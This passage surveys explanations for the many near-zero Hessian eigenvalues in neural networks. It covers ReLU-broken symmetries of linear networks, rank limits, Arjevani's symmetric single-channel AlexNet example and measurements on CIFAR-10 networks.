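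Away from a critical point, the second term can leave some curvature. Kühn and Rosenow illustrate this with the rotationally symmetric loss $(x^2+y^2-1)^2$, whose minima form a circle of radius 1. At the point $(r,0)$, the curvature in the direction of rotation is $4(r^2-1)$, which is zero at $r=1$, 0.84 at $r=1.1$ and −0.76 at $r=0.9$. The softmax symmetry is an exception because its $v$ does not depend on $\theta$, so the second term always vanishes. Arjevani notes that this symmetry therefore forces at least one zero eigenvalue per unit in the last hidden layer, even in a network that has not converged.

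The derivation fails for a permutation because it has no continuous parameter $\alpha$ to vary. Swapping the edge detector's kernels takes $(1,-1)$ directly to $(-1,1)$, and both Hessian eigenvalues are 4 at each minimum. A permutation $P$ relates the Hessians at two different points by $H(P\theta)=P\,H(\theta)\,P^\top$. Reordered copies therefore have the same eigenvalues, but the reordering does not make any of them zero.

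A VGG-16 adapted for small photographs has 4,224 convolutional filters and about 15.3 million weights. ReLU's rescaling symmetry gives one direction of zero curvature per filter. Even with the invariances that batch normalisation and softmax add, exact continuous symmetries account for only about 0.1% of the directions in weight space. By contrast, Ghorbani and colleagues found that more than 99.99% of a ResNet-32's Hessian eigenvalues were close to zero.

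### Symmetries that ReLU breaks

In a network without activation functions, inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between two layers leaves the output unchanged. In July 2026, Kühn and Rosenow proposed that most near-zero eigenvalues are remnants of these symmetries, which ReLU breaks. Physicists call such nearly flat directions pseudo-Goldstone modes.

The first example has 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs, so it has 460 weights. Without activation functions, an inserted matrix can change the weights in $20^2=400$ independent directions. The remaining 60 directions change the 3 by 20 matrix by which the network as a whole multiplies its input. At a minimum where the network matches its teacher, the Hessian has exactly 400 zero eigenvalues.

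They then introduce the nonlinearity gradually, with an activation function that leaves positive inputs alone and multiplies negative ones by $1-\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0$ the network is linear, and at $\varepsilon=1$ the function is ReLU. If the squared error is zero, the curvature along $v$ is, up to a constant, the average over the data of

$$\Big\|\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}\,v\Big\|^2.$$

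For a symmetry direction of the linear network, the expression inside the norm is zero. The nonlinearity makes this expression proportional to $\varepsilon$, and squaring it gives an eigenvalue proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. The eigenvalues for the 20 rescaling directions stay exactly zero. Nearly all the others remain proportional to $\varepsilon^2$ up to the value of $\varepsilon$ that gives ReLU.

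The law does not by itself make the eigenvalues small, since $\varepsilon=1$ is not a small number. For this network with Gaussian inputs, the Hessian is

$$H = \Big(1-\frac\varepsilon2\Big)^2H_{\text{lin}} + \Big(\frac\varepsilon2\Big)^2H_{|\cdot|},$$

where $H_{|\cdot|}$ belongs to a network with the absolute value as its activation function. At $\varepsilon=1$ both parts have a weight of ¼, and their eigenvalues have the same sum. But $H_{\text{lin}}$ has its curvature in only 60 directions, while $H_{|\cdot|}$ can spread the same total over as many as 440. The lifted eigenvalues are smaller mainly because there are so many of them, and the gap between them and the large ones is modest.

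The eigenvectors are better evidence. Kühn and Rosenow measured how much of each ReLU eigenvector lies in the linear network's flat space, on a scale from 0 to 1. A random vector would score about 0.87. The bulk eigenvectors scored close to 1 and the 60 or so strongly curved ones close to 0, apart from three outliers that arise because ReLU's outputs are positive on average. With a second hidden layer, the two groups were still distinct, but the leading eigenvectors scored about 0.2 and most eigenvalues stopped following the $\varepsilon^2$ law before $\varepsilon$ reached 1.

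### The test on CIFAR-10

Kühn and Rosenow also trained a fully connected ReLU network on CIFAR-10. It has 410,880 weights and two hidden layers of 128 units each, and it reached 53% test accuracy. They copied the trained weights into a network without hidden activation functions and worked out which directions are flat for that network.

Photographs vary much more in some directions than in others, which produces small eigenvalues without any symmetry. To limit this effect, the researchers rescaled the images so that the 100 most variable directions had equal variance and the rest had much less. The softmax symmetry leaves nine independent class scores, so the linear copy has 100 × 9 = 900 strongly curved directions.

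All but nine of the ReLU network's 900 leading eigenvectors had almost no overlap with the flat space. Later eigenvectors lay almost entirely inside it, as random vectors would (their expected score is 0.998), so the evidence comes from the leading 900. The first 5,000 eigenvectors contained 95% of the 900 curved directions, leaving 5% for the remaining 400,000 or so. With the original image variances, the first 5,000 contained 88%, and the overlap did not change sharply at 900.

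This test uses "symmetry" broadly. The flat space has 409,980 dimensions. Matrices inserted between layers account for 32,768 of them, low-variance image directions for 26,748, and softmax for 128. The other 350,336, or 85%, are changes to the first layer that the later layers of the linear copy do not pass on, because 128 hidden units feed only nine independent scores. These changes leave the linear copy's output the same, but they come more from its small number of outputs than from any interchangeability of its units.

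### How far this extends to convolution

Kühn and Rosenow tested their one-dimensional linear convolutional network with a single kernel of 11 weights, an input of width 200 and 190 output weights. The network has 11 continuous symmetries with periodic borders, but only the rescaling symmetry stays exact with ordinary borders. The eigenvectors of the 11 smallest eigenvalues nevertheless lay almost entirely in the space spanned by the 11 predicted directions. A random vector would have an overlap of only 0.055 with that space.

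This agreement is striking, but the test is narrow, and the researchers call the example "deliberately minimal". The weights were drawn at random rather than trained, and the borders, not a ReLU, broke the symmetry. Only 11 of the network's 201 directions, about 5%, are flat.

Layers with many channels have another source of flatness. If two successive linear layers have $m$ channels each, an $m\times m$ matrix can mix the channels between them in the same way at every position. This mixing gives $m^2$ flat directions. Each layer of 3 by 3 kernels has $9m^2$ weights, so there is only about one such direction for every nine weights.

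The small number of outputs can create many more flat directions than symmetry does. A linear CIFAR-10 network, however many convolutions it contains, multiplies 3,072 pixel values by a matrix with ten rows. Only the 30,720 entries of that matrix affect the output, so the Gauss-Newton matrix has at most 30,720 nonzero eigenvalues. Singh, Hofmann and Schölkopf (2023), in *The Hessian perspective into the Nature of Convolutional Neural Networks*, prove bounds of this kind and also bound the part of the Hessian that depends on the errors. The rank of the whole Hessian grows at most linearly with the number of channels, while the number of weights grows quadratically.

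The proofs require linear activations, but the bounds also held when Singh and colleagues computed exact Hessians of small convolutional networks, some with ReLU and some on CIFAR-10. This supports using linear networks as a guide to how many directions can have curvature, but the number of nonzero eigenvalues doesn't show which directions those are.

### Remnants of a more symmetric configuration

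In October 2026, Arjevani proposed a different kind of approximation, in which the comparison network can keep its ReLUs. The idea is to change the architecture or the data slightly so that the Hessian becomes highly symmetric, work out the eigenvalues of that symmetric Hessian, and then undo the change.

Symmetry can make eigenvalues of the Hessian repeat. Suppose a rotation or reflection $g$ of weight space leaves the Hessian unchanged, so that $Hg=gH$. If $Hv=\lambda v$, then $H(gv)=\lambda(gv)$, so $\lambda$ occurs at least twice unless $gv$ lies along the same line as $v$. The Hessian has this symmetry, even if the weights themselves are not symmetric, when some change to the data cancels the effect of $g$ on the network's derivative and leaves the data distribution the same.

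One example is a classifier for two clusters of points, with two inputs, two units in each hidden layer, and 18 weights and biases. Without the biases in its last layer, its nonzero eigenvalues come in three pairs. Restoring those biases splits two of the pairs, and the larger of those two pairs becomes two isolated outliers. Twelve of the 18 eigenvalues are then zero. With $k$ clusters, an eigenvalue that occurs $k-1$ times when the cluster centres are perpendicular splits into $k-1$ outliers when they are not. This produces about as many outliers as classes without adding random noise to class means.

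### An AlexNet with one channel

Arjevani's convolutional example is a variant of AlexNet with a single channel in each convolutional layer. Its input is a square image whose $n$ pixel values are independent Gaussians, and its task is to output the sum of their positive parts, $\sum_i\max(0,x_i)$.

In the solutions analysed, the first kernel is 3 by 3, with a positive weight $s$ at its centre and zeros elsewhere, so the first layer outputs $s\max(0,x_i)$ at each pixel. All later weights, except those of the final output layer, are positive, so the inputs to the later ReLUs are never negative and these ReLUs have no effect. The later layers therefore act together as one linear map, which must multiply every pixel's value by $1/s$ and add up the results. Many settings of the later weights produce this map, so the solutions form a large continuous set.

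A small change to the weights can affect the output only through the nine entries of the first kernel and the $n$ entries of the combined later map. Changing one combination of these $n+9$ numbers has no effect, because a larger $s$ cancels against a smaller later map. This leaves $n+8$ directions with curvature, however many weights the network has. There are 108 such directions for a 10 by 10 image and 1,032 for a 32 by 32 image.

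With the first kernel fixed, the problem reduces to linear regression on the positive parts of the pixels. For $s=1$, the Hessian has 1 on its diagonal and $1/\pi$ everywhere else, because the pixels are interchangeable. It has one large eigenvalue, and the other $n-1$ equal $1-1/\pi\approx0.68$. Allowing the kernel to change breaks this symmetry, since a kernel depends on which pixels are neighbours, but $n-9$ of the eigenvalues remain exactly $1-1/\pi$.

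The remaining symmetries are the eight rotations and reflections of the square. Applying one of them to both the image and the kernel transforms the layer's output in the same way, and the transformed Gaussian image is as likely as the original. A change to the kernel therefore has the same curvature as its rotated or reflected versions. For example, a change that is positive on the left and negative on the right has the same curvature as one that is positive at the top and negative at the bottom, because a quarter turn converts the first into the second. Changes to the nine kernel entries separate into two such pairs and five single patterns, such as a change to the centre alone or an equal change to all four corners. The whole network's $n+8$ nonzero eigenvalues consist of the $n-9$ equal ones, four pairs and nine single values.

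Weight sharing also produces nine outlier eigenvalues that are unrelated to classes. Eight grow in proportion to $n$ because each kernel weight acts at nearly every position. The ninth corresponds to a change in overall scale that affects all pixels in the same way, and it grows as $n^2$. For a 10 by 10 image, it is at least 3,280.

The repeated eigenvalues are exactly equal if distance is measured by changes to the first kernel and to the combined later map, but they can differ if it is measured by changes to the individual weights. The number of zero eigenvalues is the same either way.

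The network differs greatly from a real AlexNet. It has only one channel per layer, so it has no interchangeable filters, and it lacks biases, normalisation and dropout. Its task is artificial, Arjevani constructed the solutions, and only the first layer's ReLUs have any effect. Most of the flat directions come from later layers that behave like a linear network, much as in Kühn and Rosenow's comparison.

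Whether the eigenvalues are exactly zero depends on ReLU. For a three-layer network with $h$ inputs, $h$ units in each hidden layer and one output, Arjevani proves that at least $h(h-1)$ eigenvalues are zero wherever all the second layer's weights and biases are positive. This lower bound approaches half of all eigenvalues as $h$ grows, and the rescaling symmetries account for none of these zeros. Replacing ReLU with GELU, a smooth function of similar shape, removes many of these zeros.

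### Comparing the explanations

Random matrices, limited data and symmetry lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Small networks | More data than weights | Repeated nonzero eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random-matrix laws | no firm prediction, as the laws hold for large matrices | Gauss-Newton bulk moves away from zero | none, because neighbouring eigenvalues repel |
| Rank limit from finite data | zeros if examples times outputs are fewer than weights | no zeros required | no prediction |
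| Exact or approximate symmetry | same structure at any size | zeros or near-zeros remain | exact in symmetric cases, clusters nearby |

The bulk of eigenvalues near zero appears both in small networks and with large samples, which favours symmetry as the explanation. The CIFAR-10 test is useful because finite data doesn't limit the rank of the Gauss-Newton matrix there. Its 50,000 images, with nine independent scores each, would allow a rank of 450,000, more than the network's 410,880 weights. Yet the number of strongly curved directions was close to the 900 that the linear copy predicted.

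Repeated eigenvalues distinguish the accounts most clearly. For the task of summing positive parts, a fully connected three-layer network with ten inputs and ten units in each hidden layer has 231 weights and biases. At the solutions that Arjevani analyses, 120 eigenvalues are zero and, with a suitable measure of distance, the other 111 take at most ten different values. A random symmetric matrix would almost never have two equal eigenvalues. But this task is synthetic and its data are perfectly symmetric. With photographs, one would expect clusters of eigenvalues at best, and those within a cluster could still repel each other, so the random-matrix spacings that Baskerville and colleagues measured in a LeNet are not evidence against symmetry.

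Limited data still contributes to flatness in large classifiers. In the VGG-16 that Granziol measured on CIFAR-100, it limits the rank of the Gauss-Newton matrix, which makes two thirds of the eigenvalues zero without any symmetry. The rank limit doesn't explain why many of the remaining third are small. If a linear version of the network were a fair guide, at most 307,200 directions, or 2%, would have strong curvature.

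The network's remaining errors also affect the bulk. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) split the Hessian of a VGG11 trained on MNIST into a Gauss-Newton part and a residual part, which depends on those errors. On the training data, most of the visible bulk came from the residual part, and the Gauss-Newton bulk was much narrower. The Gauss-Newton matrix alone can therefore explain why so many directions are nearly flat, but not how far the eigenvalues spread around zero.

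Flatness does not indicate how good a minimum is, at least in two-layer teacher-student networks with spurious minima. *Analytic Characterization of the Hessian in Shallow ReLU Models* (2020) shows that as these networks grow, the curvature at some spurious minima approaches the curvature at the global minimum, so one cannot distinguish them by the eigenvalues of the Hessian.

### Trained convolutional networks of ordinary size

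For ordinary convolutional networks, researchers have mostly measured the distribution of eigenvalues and the few largest ones. *PyHessian* (2019) did so for ResNets with 20 to 56 layers on CIFAR-10. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports nine outliers on CIFAR-10, the largest about 62,000 times as large as a typical bulk eigenvalue. Nine is one fewer than the number of classes, as in Kühn and Rosenow's network, but explanations based on class means predict about the same number.

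The usual method for estimating the distribution is also poor at finding repeated eigenvalues. *Analysis of stochastic Lanczos quadrature for spectrum approximation* (2021), whose test cases include a ResNet-20, explains that the method represents a tight cluster by a single point until it has run for many steps. Until then, it cannot distinguish equal eigenvalues from close ones. The eigenvectors also depend on the amount of data. In *Hessian Surgery*, the space spanned by the nine leading eigenvectors differed by an average angle of 24° between samples of 128 and 512 images.

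Arjevani examined the features of a ResNet-18 trained on MNIST for symmetry. The features of different classes became more nearly interchangeable towards the last blocks, which could make the Hessian eigenvalues cluster in the layers that follow. A three-layer network trained on MNIST showed such clusters, but Arjevani did not measure the Hessian of the ResNet-18.

No one has yet tested whether the bulk eigenvectors of a trained, multi-channel convolutional network lie in the directions that approximate symmetries predict. The main obstacle is the lack of a list of directions to test. Kühn and Rosenow say that padding, pooling and channel mixing each require working out the approximate symmetries specific to the architecture, and shortcuts and batch normalisation would presumably require the same. Size is less of an obstacle, since the ResNet-32 that Ghorbani and colleagues studied has 460,000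 weights, only slightly more than Kühn and Rosenow's fully connected network.
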